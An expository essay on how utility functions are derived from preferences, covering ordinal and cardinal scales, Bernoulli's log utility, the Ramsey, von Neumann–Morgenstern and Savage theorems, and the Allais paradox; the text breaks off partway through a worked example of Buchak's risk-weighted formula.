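# Deriving a Utility Function from a Person's Preferences

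## Rankings, scales and the first idea of expected utility

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome a person might face, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers. Economists and decision theorists use these functions to describe and predict choices, and to advise people on decisions with uncertain results, such as whether to insure a house, have an operation or change jobs. Public bodies need similar measures. The open textbook chapter *Utilities* gives the example of the World Health Organization, which values medical treatments in quality-adjusted life-years, a unit that counts a year in perfect health as 1 and death as 0.

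Nobody can measure a person's utilities directly, but the person's preferences show in their choices and in their answers to questions. Deriving a utility function means working backwards from these preferences to numerical utilities, and the first difficulty is finding out how much the preferences determine about those numbers.

### Preferences as a ranking

Decision theorists begin with the preference relation, a person's ranking of options taken two at a time. Given options A and B, the person finds A better, finds B better, or is indifferent, which means finding them equally good. Some options are plain outcomes, such as a particular job or sum in the bank at the end of the year. Others are lotteries, which in this technical sense are any options that yield each of several outcomes with a stated probability. For example, an operation with a 90 per cent chance of a cure and a 10 per cent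 chance of no improvement is a lottery.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out two conditions that a ranking must meet before anyone can turn it into numbers. Completeness requires that the person can compare any two options on the list. This is easy to accept for investment portfolios, but much less obvious when the choice is between two more people in the world learning to read and two more people living to sixty. Transitivity requires that someone who finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, also finds C at least as good as A.

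The usual defence of transitivity uses a series of trades. Suppose a woman finds B at least as good as A and C at least as good as B, but strictly prefers A to C. If she owns A, she should be willing to swap it for B, then swap B for C, and then pay a dollar to swap C for A. She then has A again but is a dollar poorer, even though she agreed to every trade.

Preferences over a finite list of options can be represented by numbers exactly when they are complete and transitive. If they are, the options can be ranked from worst to best, with ties sharing a place, and any numbers that increase from worst to best will represent the preferences. If the preferences run in a circle, no numbers can represent them, because A would need a lower number than B, B a lower number than C, and C a lower number than A.

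Theorists disagree about what a preference is, and this affects what can be measured. Many economists have treated preference as just a pattern of choice. On that view completeness holds automatically, since a person who has to choose will choose something. Most philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, take preference to be a judgement that explains the choice. A person can then pick one of two options without having ranked them, so an observer can't infer a preference from the choice alone.

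### One ranking, many numberings

A man with three job offers ranks the teaching post first, the accounting post second and the night-watchman's post third. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent this ranking, but so do 100, 2 and 1, because both sets put the jobs in the right order. The ranking gives no reason to prefer one set to the other. Numbers that represent only the order of the outcomes are called an ordinal utility.

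The arbitrariness is harmless as long as the man is choosing among sure things, because both sets of numbers rank the teaching post first. It matters when there is risk. The standard single figure for a lottery over sums of money is its expected value, which is the total of each sum multiplied by its probability. A half chance of 100 ducats and a half chance of nothing has an expected value of 50 ducats. Replacing the sums of money with their utilities in this calculation gives the lottery's expected utility.

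Suppose the man can choose between the second job for certain and a coin toss between the first job and the third. With the values 3, 2 and 1, the toss averages 2, the same as the second job, so he should be indifferent. With 100, 2 and 1, the toss averages 50.5, so he should take it. With 3, 2.9 and 1, it averages 2, which is less than 2.9, so he should refuse it. All three sets of numbers match his ranking but lead to different choices, so the ranking alone cannot guide a choice between risks.

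A ranking doesn't measure the distances between outcomes. In an example from *Utilities*, Alice and Bob rate the same four books, Alice with 4, 3, 3, 1 and Bob with 4, 2, 2, 1. Both lists give the same ranking. Alice presumably scored the middle books higher because she finds them closer to the best one than Bob does, but the ranking omits this.

Temperature is the standard comparison. Someone who dips a hand into three basins of water can rank them from coldest to hottest, and any three increasing numbers would record that ranking. A thermometer also makes the differences comparable. Readings of 10, 20 and 30 degrees Celsius correspond to 50, 68 and 86 degrees Fahrenheit, and on both scales the step from the first basin to the second equals the step from the second to the third. The scales differ in both unit and zero point, and the different zero points change the ratios, so 20 is twice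 10 but 68 is not twice 50.

Cardinal utility is a scale of the thermometer's kind. Its zero point and unit are free, and everything else is fixed. If u is one such function for a person, then every other acceptable one has the form

u′ = a·u + b, with a greater than zero.

Suppose the jobs have utilities of 100, 2 and 1 on a cardinal scale. Doubling each number and adding one gives 201, 5 and 3, which carry the same information. The gap between the first job and the second is still 98 times the gap between the second and the third, and the coin toss still beats the second job. No such rescaling turns 3, 2, 1 into 100, 2, 1, so on a cardinal scale those two sets of numbers describe people with different preferences.

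Even a cardinal scale applies to only one person. Two people may rank three holidays the same way and agree about every lottery over them, yet one may see the best holiday as a dream come true while the other sees it as, in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "the best of a bad lot". Their numbers can match exactly, but that doesn't justify adding them together or saying who would gain more.

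### Bernoulli's utility of money

The idea of averaging utilities is much older than this vocabulary. Early writers on probability held that a gamble is worth its expected value in money, no matter who holds it. The Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli disagreed in a Latin paper of 1738, translated into English as *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1954). He imagined a very poor man who gets a lottery ticket with an even chance of paying twenty thousand ducats or nothing, so that its expected value is ten thousand. Bernoulli thought the man would not be foolish to sell it for nine thousand, but that a rich man would be foolish not to buy it at that price. He argued that the price of a thing is the same for everyone, but its utility depends on the circumstances of the person who gets it.

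He then proposed that any small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to what a person already owns, so a ducat adds ten times as much utility for someone with a hundred ducats as for someone with a thousand. Adding up these small gains makes utility the logarithm of wealth. A gamble is worth the sure gain whose utility equals the gamble's average utility.

Under Bernoulli's rule, even a fair bet leaves both gamblers worse off. If two players with 100 ducats each stake 50 on a fair coin, each will end with either 50 or 150. By the rule, that prospect is worth the square root of 50 × 150, a little under 87 ducats, so each player loses the equivalent of about 13 ducats by agreeing to play.

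The same rule explains why people turn down bets that favour them. A coin toss on which a man wins 50 ducats or loses 40 has an expected gain of 5 ducats. If he starts with 100 ducats, he would finish with 150 or 60. The square root of 150 × 60 is about 94.9, less than the 100 he already has, so he should decline. A man with 200 ducats would finish with 250 or 160, and the square root of their product is exactly 200, so the bet is neither good nor bad for him, and anyone richer should take it.

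Bernoulli found the same pattern in marine insurance. A merchant expects a cargo worth 10,000 rubles on a route where five ships in a hundred sink, and the cheapest insurance costs 800 rubles. The average loss is only 500 rubles, so he would have more money on average without insurance. Bernoulli calculated that the merchant should still insure the cargo if his other wealth is less than about 5,043 rubles, and that an insurer needs at least about 14,243 rubles to take on the risk sensibly. When both conditions hold, the contract leaves both of them better off, which expected monetary value cannot explain.

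Daniel Bernoulli's work began with a puzzle about a game his cousin Nicolas had devised, now called the St Petersburg game. Peter tosses a coin until it lands heads. He pays Paul one ducat if that happens on the first throw, two on the second, four on the third, and so on. Each possible throw adds half a ducat to the expected value, and the number of throws has no limit, so the expected value is infinite. Yet Nicolas observed that any sensible man would gladly sell his place in the game for twenty ducats. With logarithmic utility, the game is worth two ducats to Paul if he owns nothing and about six if he has a thousand.

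Bernoulli made a strong case that money and utility differ, but a weaker one for the logarithm. He called his assumption highly probable and admitted exceptions, such as a rich prisoner who needs two thousand more ducats to buy his freedom and would value that sum more than a poorer man does. The Genevan mathematician Gabriel Cramer had already solved the same puzzle under two different assumptions, in a letter of 1728 that Bernoulli quotes. If sums above roughly 17 million ducats bring no further satisfaction, the game is worth 13 ducats. If satisfaction grows as the square root of wealth, it is worth just under 3. All of these curves make the game's value finite, so the puzzle gives no reason to choose among them.

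Bernoulli did not derive his utility function from anyone's preferences. His curve was a hypothesis about people in general, which he proposed without questioning anybody. He also stated the rule of averaging utilities as a principle, without arguing for it from what people prefer.

### Why economists kept only the order

In the late nineteenth century, economists made utility the foundation of price theory. Most of them, including Alfred Marshall and Léon Walras, thought utility was a quantity that could be measured with enough facts. Around 1900 the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto gave up that belief. In *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value*, Hicks and Allen (1934) explained his reasoning plainly and rebuilt the theory of demand on it.

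A person's ranking of all the baskets of goods on the market is easy to work out from their utility function, but the ranking doesn't identify a single function. The square of the original function, or any other function that rises whenever the original rises, gives the same ranking. Five successive positions might be numbered 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, or 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, or 1, 2, 4, 5, 7. Hicks and Allen held that nothing in a person's actual behaviour could favour one of these series over another.

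The steps are equal in the first series and grow in the second. Taking square roots of the first series would give steps that shrink. Whether an extra unit of something adds less utility than the one before therefore depends on the numbering, not on the person. This undermines Bernoulli's explanation, which depends entirely on the steps shrinking.

Hicks and Allen replaced marginal utility, the utility of one more unit of a good, with the marginal rate of substitution, which is the amount of one good that would just make up for losing a small unit of another. That amount follows from the person's ranking alone, and in equilibrium it must equal the ratio of the market prices. The American economist Irving Fisher had already pointed out that the theory of market equilibrium needs no information beyond which trades would leave people indifferent. There is little reason to assume that satisfaction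 is measurable if a theory of prices works without that assumption and no observation of shoppers could supply the measurement.

The historian Ivan Moscati has shown that the history of utility measurement is less neat than textbooks often suggest when they say that cardinal utility prevailed until about 1900 and ordinal utility then replaced it. In *Were Jevons, Menger and Walras really cardinalists?* (2013), Moscati argues that the prevailing idea of measurement from 1870 to 1910 was the classical one, which meant finding the ratio of a thing to a unit, as with lengths and weights. This is a stricter standard than today's notion of cardinal utility, which lets both the zero and the unit be chosen freely, as on a thermometer. According to a companion history by Moscati (2013), the current notion entered economics between 1909 and 1944, while the ordinal view was winning. The early economists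 were therefore looking for more than cardinal utility in today's sense, and their failure to find it did not rule out the weaker kind.

Pareto's argument does support the weaker claim, but only for choices among baskets of goods that a person is sure to get. For those choices, only the order of the numbers matters. But people also make choices that involve risk, such as insuring cargoes and turning down bets. Squaring all the numbers leaves every choice among sure things unchanged, but it can reverse a choice between lotteries, as the three job offers showed. Hicks and Allen themselves named risk as a field in which the new logic of choice should prove useful. Ten years later, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used preferences between lotteries to bring back cardinal utility.

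Their result shows how to get numbers that carry more information than a ranking, a problem Bernoulli and Pareto had left open. The next question is a practical one, how to ask a person for those numbers and get answers one can trust. The last question is harder to settle by better measurement. A utility function describes what someone wants at a given time, but people change, so we also have to decide whose preferences count when the person who gave the answers no longer wants the same things.

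## Building a utility function from choices between lotteries (1926–1954)

Choices among sure things show the order of a person's utilities but not the distances between them. Suppose a woman chooses tea over coffee and coffee over milk. If tea has utility 1 and coffee 0, milk must be below 0, but her choices fit −1 just as well as −7. The online textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses these drinks to explain that a defender of cardinal utility has to show that some fact about the woman's preferences makes one number for milk right and the other wrong, once a zero point and a unit are chosen.

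In his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability", the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey showed that a person's preferences between gambles contain the missing information. Eight years later, Hicks and Allen argued that economists could do without it. Von Neumann rediscovered Ramsey's idea, and he and Morgenstern published a simpler version.

### Ramsey's even-chance proposition

Ramsey mainly wanted to measure belief. The difficulty with using bets, the obvious method, is that a person's willingness to bet on a horse depends both on how likely she thinks it is to win and on how much she wants the prize. To separate the two, Ramsey looked for a proposition whose probability he could establish before he knew any of her utilities.

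The proposition has to be one she doesn't care about in itself, such as that the number of stars is even. Ramsey called such propositions ethically neutral. Whatever else she gets, she must be indifferent to whether the proposition is true. If she supports a football team, the proposition can't be that her team wins tonight, because she would prefer a prize with a victory to the same prize with a defeat.

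Call the neutral proposition N, and take two prizes, a and b, of which she prefers a. Offer her a choice between "a if N is true, b if it is false" and "b if N is true, a if it is false". If she thought N more likely than not, she would want the better prize to depend on its being true. If she is indifferent, she must think N exactly as likely as not. In symbols, with q for her probability of N,

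q·u(a) + (1 − q)·u(b) = q·u(b) + (1 − q)·u(a),

which simplifies to (2q − 1)·(u(a) − u(b)) = 0. Since she likes one prize better than the other, u(a) − u(b) isn't zero, so q must be one half. The test works without any numbers for the prizes.

An even-chance proposition makes it possible to compare differences in value. Suppose she is indifferent between "a if N, d if not" and "b if N, c if not". All four prizes carry the same weight of one half, so u(a) + u(d) = u(b) + u(c), and therefore

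u(a) − u(b) = u(c) − u(d).

Moving from b to a on one side of the gamble exactly makes up for moving from c to d on the other.

The same technique settles the question about milk. If the woman finds coffee exactly as good as "tea if N, milk if not", then coffee lies halfway between tea and milk, so milk is −1. If milk were −7, the gamble would average −3 and she would prefer the coffee. The technique also works for other drinks. If cocoa is as good to her as an even chance of tea or coffee, its utility is ½. If she is indifferent between "coffee if N, champagne if not" and "cocoa if N, tea if not", the second gamble averages ¾, so the first must too, which makes champagne 1.5.

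We can then use these utilities to measure her beliefs. Suppose she finds cocoa exactly as good as a bet that gives her champagne if a certain horse wins and coffee if it loses. Her probability that the horse wins is the difference in utility between cocoa and coffee divided by the difference between champagne and coffee, which is 0.5 ÷ 1.5, or one third.

Ramsey's method requires a neutral proposition that the person considers exactly as likely to be true as false and, for each even gamble, an outcome that she finds exactly as good. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* objects that a person who lacked either would not be irrational. Ramsey's proof is also "somewhat incomplete", as Elliott (2017) notes in *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*, which offers a new theorem in its place.

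### The axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern

Von Neumann and Morgenstern avoided the problem of measuring belief by using lotteries with stated probabilities. They presented their theory in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) and added the proof in the 1947 edition. They proved that if a person's preferences between lotteries meet certain conditions, a utility function for that person exists.

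In the conditions that follow, A ≻ B means the person prefers A to B, A ∼ B means she is indifferent between them, and A ≽ B means she finds A at least as good as B. The expression pA + (1 − p)C stands for a lottery that yields A with probability p and otherwise C. A and C may themselves be lotteries.

Completeness and transitivity are the same two conditions as for a ranking of outcomes, but here they apply to every lottery as well:

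A ≽ B or B ≽ A, for any A and B.

If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.

Continuity requires that any option ranked between two others has a tipping point, a mixture of the better and the worse that is exactly as good as the option in the middle:

If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then there is a probability p for which B ∼ pA + (1 − p)C.

A woman violates continuity if she prefers two dollars to one and one dollar to death, but would not accept even the tiniest chance of death to get the second dollar. Her preferences are consistent, but no ordinary number can express how much worse death is for her, so the method fails.

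Independence requires that a part shared by two lotteries makes no difference to the choice between them:

A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C, for any C and any p above zero.

For example, suppose someone would rather go to a concert than a film. If a coin toss will decide whether she goes out or stays at home, she should still want the outing to be the concert, because the chance of staying at home is the same either way.

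The main argument for independence is that a lottery's prizes exclude each other. Goods that someone owns together can affect each other's value, as a left shoe is worth more to someone who has the right one. The concert and the evening at home can't affect each other's value in this way, because she will never have both. The economist Paul Samuelson resisted independence until 1950, when he accepted this argument. The argument rules out one reason for violating the axiom, but there may be others, and many people violate it in experiments.

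Von Neumann and Morgenstern did not list independence among their axioms, which confused their early readers. In *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*, Fishburn and Wakker (1995) trace the omission to an unusual starting point. Von Neumann and Morgenstern grouped together all the lotteries a person finds equally good, called each group a utility, and assumed they could combine these groups using probabilities. This only makes sense if replacing a lottery with an equally good one never changes the value of the combination, which is a form of independence.

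Von Neumann and Morgenstern compared their procedure to the addition of masses. If two stones have the same mass, exchanging one for the other in a sack leaves the sack's total mass unchanged. Physicists have established this by experiment, but Fishburn and Wakker point out that the corresponding claim about lotteries, known as independence, has no such support. Jacob Marschak and John Nash published the first explicit statements of independence in the same issue of *Econometrica* in 1950. Two years later, Edmond Malinvaud explained how von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory had already contained it implicitly.

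The proof also relies on a rule called reduction, which requires a person to judge a lottery whose prizes are further lotteries only by the final chances of each outcome. For example, a half chance of winning a ticket with a half chance of a car counts as a quarter chance of the car. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* lists reduction as a fifth axiom, while other presentations build it into the definition of a lottery. Either way, the theory does not cover people who enjoy the suspense of a second draw.

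### From the axioms to the numbers

When the number of outcomes is finite, the proof also gives a method for finding the utilities. For example, a violinist might have four possible futures. Outcome A is the leader's chair in an orchestra, B is an ordinary seat in the same orchestra, C is a job teaching children, and D is giving up music.

She can rank the four outcomes because her preferences are complete and transitive. Suppose the order is A, B, C, D, from best to worst. If she were indifferent among all of them, any constant would serve as her utility function. Otherwise, the worst outcome, D, gets a utility of 0 and the best, A, gets a utility of 1.

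The measuring scale is a series of reference lotteries, each of which gives the best outcome, A, with probability p and otherwise the worst, D. By continuity, at least one of these lotteries is as good to her as the ordinary seat. Suppose it is the one with p = 0.8, and that she finds teaching as good as the one with p = 0.3. These probabilities become the utilities, so u(B) = 0.8 and u(C) = 0.3.

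For this to work, each outcome must match only one reference lottery, which independence guarantees. For example, the reference lotteries with 0.8 and 0.3 chances of A both contain a 0.3 chance of A and a 0.2 chance of D. They differ only in the remaining 0.5, which yields A in the first lottery and D in the second. She prefers A to D, so by independence she prefers the first lottery. The same reasoning applies to any two different chances, so she always prefers a higher chance of the best outcome and can't be indifferent between two different reference lotteries.

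Now suppose she must choose between two auditions. One gives her an even chance of B or C, and the other gives her an even chance of A or D. She has never considered this choice, but her earlier answers determine which audition she prefers.

By independence, she can replace B in the first audition with its matching reference lottery without making the audition better or worse. She can then do the same with C. The audition is now an even chance of two reference lotteries, one with a 0.8 chance of A and the other with a 0.3 chance. By reduction, it is as good as a single reference lottery whose chance of A is

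½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.3 = 0.55.

The other audition is already a reference lottery, with a 0.5 chance of A. The audition for B or C is better because 0.55 is more than 0.5.

The same steps work for every lottery over the four outcomes. If a lottery yields each outcome xᵢ with probability pᵢ, then replacing the outcomes with their reference lotteries and reducing the result gives an overall chance of A equal to

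p₁·u(x₁) + p₂·u(x₂) + … + pₙ·u(xₙ).

This sum is the lottery's expected utility. The proof also justifies Bernoulli's rule of averaging utilities, which had lacked an argument. Each utility on this scale is a probability of getting the best outcome, so averaging utilities is the ordinary way to calculate an overall probability from several stages. The converse of the theorem also holds, since anyone who always chooses the lottery with the highest expected utility satisfies the axioms.

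Von Neumann and Morgenstern admitted that they had practically defined utility as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate". The theorem still has content, because theorists can choose numbers that make a person maximise expected utility only if the person's preferences satisfy the axioms, and real preferences can violate them. For example, the violinist could answer the two matching questions as above and still choose the audition for A or D, in which case no utility function would fit all her answers.

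Outcomes better than the current best or worse than the current worst can be added later without changing the existing utilities. If a solo career becomes possible, and she finds the leader's chair exactly as good as a 0.4 chance of the solo career and a 0.6 chance of giving up music, the solo career has a utility of 1 ÷ 0.4, or 2.5. For an outcome worse than the one set at zero, if a lottery with a chance x of the outcome set at 1 and a chance 1 − x of the new outcome is exactly as good as the outcome at zero, the new outcome's utility is −x/(1 − x). For example, if the woman with the drinks found coffee exactly as good as a 7/8 chance of tea and a 1/8 chance of milk, her utility for milk would be −7.

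### Why only the zero point and the unit are free

The violinist's numbers depend on assigning 0 to giving up music and 1 to the leader's chair. Any other two numbers would work, as long as the better outcome gets the higher one. The theorem's uniqueness result shows that nothing else about the scale is arbitrary.

One half of the proof shows that rescaling u to u′ = a·u + b, where a is greater than zero, doesn't change the ranking of lotteries by their averages. The probabilities in any lottery add up to 1, so its average under u′ is a times its average under u, plus b. Because a is positive, a lottery with a higher average than another under u also has a higher average under u′.

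The other half shows that no other changes are possible. Suppose v is any function whose averages rank all the lotteries as the violinist does. Write b for v(D) and a for v(A) − v(D), which must be positive because she prefers A to D. She finds each outcome x exactly as good as a reference lottery with chance u(x) of A, so v must give the two the same value:

v(x) = u(x)·v(A) + (1 − u(x))·v(D) = a·u(x) + b.

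So v is just u with a different zero point and unit.

The table below shows her utilities, a rescaled version of them, and a set of squares. The outcomes rank in the same order in all three columns.

| | u | 50u + 10 | u² |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, leader's chair | 1 | 60 | 1 |
| B, ordinary seat | 0.8 | 50 | 0.64 |
| C, teaching | 0.3 | 25 | 0.09 |
| D, giving up music | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Even chance of B or C | 0.55 | 37.5 | 0.365 |
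| Even chance of A or D | 0.5 | 35 | 0.5 |

The rescaled numbers lead to the same choice of audition, but the squared numbers reverse it, although they would work just as well for choices among guaranteed outcomes.

As with temperatures, ratios of the numbers themselves have no meaning. B divided by C is about 2.7 in the first column and 2 in the second. Ratios of differences stay the same, because rescaling multiplies every difference by the same factor a. In both columns, the gap between B and C is 2.5 times the gap between A and B.

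The figure of 2.5 is the odds at which a gamble between the leader's chair and teaching is exactly as good to her as the ordinary seat. These are odds of 5 to 2 in favor of the leader's chair, or a 5/7 chance of getting it.

### Units and baselines

The online post *Pinpointing Utility* (2013) keeps track of the arbitrary parts of a utility scale by naming them. For example, a number for the utility of being turned into a whale for a day means nothing until someone specifies a baseline and a unit. If the baseline is a normal day and the unit is the improvement a tasty sandwich makes to that day, a person might put the whale-day at 500 sandwiches above normal.

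This means that on an otherwise normal day, the person would be indifferent between a guaranteed sandwich and a 1/500 chance of the whale-day. It doesn't mean they would trade the whale-day for 500 sandwiches, since nobody could eat that many.

A statement of this kind is useful because it can be combined with others. Suppose the person also finds the sandwich exactly as good as a 30 per cent chance of sun instead of the usual rain. Measured as improvements on a normal day, the two indifferences are

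sandwich = 1/500 × whale-day

sandwich = 0.3 × sunny day.

A sunny day is therefore worth 1/0.3 sandwiches, or 1/150 of a whale-day. The person ought to be indifferent between a guaranteed sunny day and a 1/150 chance of a whale-day, although nobody has asked them to compare the two. If they are not, at least one of their three judgements has to change.

But these equations do not justify adding goods together. Even if one sandwich equals a 1/500 chance of the whale-day, two sandwiches may not equal a 1/250 chance, because the second may add less than the first. Utilities belong to complete outcomes, and a day with two sandwiches is a different outcome from a day with one. Similarly, the improvements from sun and a sandwich may not add up on a day with both. They add up only if the person is indifferent between an even chance of both or neither and an even chance of only the sun or only the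 sandwich, and the axioms do not guarantee this indifference.

*Pinpointing Utility* also recommends a scale from 0 to 1 for any single decision, with the worst available option at 0 and the best at 1. In its example, a choice among three torments in hell, the least bad torment gets a 1, and the decision then has the same form as choosing lunch. A negative utility therefore doesn't show that an outcome is bad in itself, because a different baseline would make the number positive.

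### Savage's theorem

Few real decisions come with stated probabilities. Nobody can tell a farmer the exact chance of a drought or an investor the exact chance that a firm will fail. The American statistician Leonard Savage dealt with this problem in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) by deriving a person's probabilities and utilities from the same set of preferences.

Gaifman and Liu, in *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory*, list the four ingredients of Savage's system: a set of possible states of the world, a set of consequences, a set of acts, and a preference relation over the acts. An act assigns a consequence to each state. For example, planting wheat might lead to a good harvest if it rains and a ruined one if it doesn't.

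Ramsey had measured utilities first and then used them to find probabilities, but Savage started with probabilities. If a farmer can win the same prize by betting on a drought or on a frost, and she prefers to bet on the drought, she must think a drought more likely. One of Savage's axioms requires her to make the same choice whatever the prize, so that her choice depends on her beliefs and not on her taste for a particular reward.

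These comparisons only rank events by likelihood. To turn the ranking into numbers, Savage assumed that the world can always be divided into events as unlikely as one wishes. Ten tosses of a coin have 1,024 possible sequences, which the farmer presumably considers equally likely. If she would rather bet on a drought than on a set of 300 sequences, but rather bet on a set of 310 than on a drought, her probability of a drought lies between about 0.293 and 0.303. More tosses narrow the range. Once every event has a probability, each act is in effect a lottery, and utilities can be derived as von Neumann and Morgenstern derived them. The probabilities are unique, and so are the utilities, apart from their zero point and unit.

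Savage's counterpart to independence is the sure-thing principle. If two acts have the same consequences whenever some event does not happen, the choice between them should not depend on what those shared consequences are. Fishburn and Wakker recount Savage's informal example of a businessman who would buy a property if he knew the Republicans would win the next election, and would also buy it if he knew the Democrats would. He should therefore buy it without waiting for the result.

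*Savage for dummies and experts* (Abdellaoui and Wakker, 2020) describes Savage's work as the most convincing justification for maximising expected utility with personal probabilities. But *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* argues that some of Savage's axioms cannot seriously be considered requirements of rationality. The assumption about ever less likely events is hard to defend as such a requirement, since it rules out anyone who recognises only a few possible states of the world. Savage also needed acts that have the same consequence in every state. If a dry walk home is one of the consequences, the person has to rank an act that guarantees a dry walk home even in a downpour.

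The uniqueness of the probabilities also depends on Savage's assumption that a consequence is worth the same in every state, which choices cannot confirm. Suppose the farmer thinks a drought has a probability of one third, but any extra money would be worth twice as much to her in a drought. She will then be indifferent between betting on a drought and betting against one for the same prize, because half the chance of winning is offset by twice the value of the prize. Savage's method would put her probability of a drought at one half. Ramsey's insistence on a neutral proposition guards against the same kind of mistake.

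### What the theorem leaves open

None of these methods can work from a record of a person's actual choices. The violinist has never faced most of the lotteries in the proof, so the theory has to use what she would choose. But offering her a choice can change what she believes. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a person who wants peace in Syria and would also like to be able to play the piano. To compare the two desires, someone might offer a lottery with a one-quarter chance of peace and a three-quarter chance of musical skill. Anyone who took this offer seriously would have to revise their whole view of how the world works, so their answer might not reflect their earlier beliefs and preferences. The methods therefore need the person's present ranking of the options, which their choices only partly reveal.

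The axioms also place no limits on what a person may want. A person can satisfy them whether she is greedy, devoted to others or bent on self-destruction. The violinist might prefer the ordinary seat because of the salary or because her brother plays in the orchestra, and either reason could produce the same 0.8. The theorem does not assume that she calculates anything; it shows only that her preferences are those of someone who maximises the average of u.

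The theorem doesn't make utilities comparable between people either. Suppose one holiday gives Ann a utility of 1 and Ben 0, while another gives Ann 0 and Ben 0.6. The first holiday has the higher total, 1 against 0.6. But multiplying all of Ben's utilities by ten describes his preferences equally well, and the second holiday then has the higher total, 6 against 1. If Ann cares about Ben's happiness, it affects her utilities, but they still describe only her own preferences.

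Finally, vNM utility does not measure pleasure or satisfaction. *Pinpointing Utility* considers a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of doubling a person's remaining life and a 40 per cent chance of killing them at once. Someone with 40 years left who accepts would live another 48 years on average. If every year added the same utility, they should accept, but most people presumably would not. A person who refuses must assign the second 40 years less than two thirds of the vNM utility of the first 40. They might still expect to enjoy all those years equally and refuse only because they dislike risking everything at once. The theorem gives the same numbers whether the refusal comes from how they value the years or from how they feel about risk.

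This limits what the theorem can prove about how people ought to choose. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* sets out the usual argument in three steps. The first is that a rational person's preferences satisfy the axioms, the second is that preferences satisfying the axioms maximise the average of some function, and the third is that this function is the person's true utility function. Together they imply that a rational person ranks lotteries by their expected utility. The theorem proves only the second step, so a critic can accept the proof and still reject the axioms or deny that the function measures how much the person values each outcome.

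## Disputes over the axioms and over what the numbers measure (1952 to now)

The French economist Maurice Allais accepted that expected utility follows from the axioms, but he rejected one of them, independence. He argued against it using two hypothetical choices that theorists still debate.

### The Allais choices

In May 1952 the leading decision theorists met at a conference in Paris. Leonard Savage had come to present the theory he would publish two years later, and Allais tested him during a lunch break, according to *Savage’s response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, 2020). The prizes in Allais's test were 100 million and 500 million francs (Mongin, 2019, *The Allais paradox*). Savage later restated the choices in dollars.

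In the first choice, Gamble 1 pays $500,000 for certain. Gamble 2 gives a 10 per cent chance of $2,500,000, an 89 per cent chance of $500,000 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. In the second choice, Gamble 3 gives an 11 per cent chance of $500,000 and Gamble 4 gives a 10 per cent chance of $2,500,000, and both pay nothing otherwise.

Savage picked Gamble 1 and Gamble 4, and later explained why many people would do the same. Gamble 1 guarantees a fortune, and the chance of a larger one doesn't seem worth even a small risk of ending up with nothing. Gambles 3 and 4 will both probably pay nothing, and their chances of paying out, 11 and 10 per cent, seem nearly the same, so the larger prize in Gamble 4 looks better.

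No utility function fits both picks. The zero point is free, so let nothing have a utility of 0, and write m for the utility of $500,000 and M for the utility of $2,500,000. Preferring Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 requires

m > 0.10·M + 0.89·m, and therefore 0.11·m > 0.10·M.

Preferring Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 requires

0.10·M > 0.11·m.

No values of m and M satisfy both conditions. Bernoulli's explanation of caution, that extra money adds less and less utility, therefore can't account for the picks.

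Allais reported that 46 per cent of the answers to a questionnaire he sent out in 1952 violated expected utility in this way. Five experimental studies from 1968 to 1979 found rates between 27 and 61 per cent, most of them below 42 per cent. Mongin notes that people who violate the theory mostly pick Gambles 1 and 4, and seldom 2 and 3. Random slips alone would probably produce both patterns.

### An error or a reasonable choice?

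The experiments count against expected utility as a description of how people choose, but Allais was challenging it as a standard for rational choice. He offered his two choices as evidence that a rational person could violate that standard. Mongin shows from the conference record that hardly anyone in Paris defended the theory as a description. Paul Samuelson gave up its empirical validity and defended it only as a standard for rational choice.

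Savage decided that he had made a mistake. He imagined a lottery with 100 tickets that would produce all four gambles:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

If the winning ticket is between 12 and 100, Savage's pick makes no difference in either choice. He therefore looked only at tickets 1 to 11, where both choices are between $500,000 outright and ten chances in eleven of $2,500,000. He preferred the outright gift, so he kept his preference for Gamble 1 and switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. He wrote that he had "corrected an error". In a passage quoted in The Big Questions' *the noble savage* (2010), he granted that preferences are subjective and so, in one important sense, can't be wrong, but he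 thought his had been wrong in a subtler sense.

Dietrich and colleagues defend the way Savage reasoned. He asked himself what he wanted if one of the first eleven tickets won, saw that his choice made no difference if any other ticket won, and put the two answers together, without starting from the claim that rationality requires his axiom. But they deny that his example entitles economists to treat other people's violations as errors. The axiom alone doesn't even identify which preference is wrong. Savage could also have become consistent by switching from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, and his own taste for the outright gift determined which preference he changed.

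Allais argued that the shared tickets can matter to the choice. A very prudent person values the certainty of Gamble 1, he said, and neither gamble in the second choice offers certainty. He also argued that the chances in a lottery can complement each other, so the value of eleven tickets for a fortune can depend on whether the other 89 pay the same fortune or nothing. This challenges the argument that had persuaded Samuelson, that a lottery's prizes can't affect each other's value because only one of them will be won. When the person chooses, any of the 100 tickets could still be drawn, so they face all the possible prizes together.

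The philosopher Lara Buchak turned this concern for the whole gamble into a formula in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). The formula starts with the utility of the gamble's worst outcome and adds each possible improvement in utility, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. Expected utility uses the probability itself as the weight. A person who cares a great deal about the guaranteed minimum gives improvements less weight than their probabilities.

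Suppose that r squares the probability, and that $500,000 has a utility of 1 and $2,500,000 a utility of 2. Gamble 1 is worth 1. Gamble 2 is worth

0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × (2 − 1) = 0.9901,

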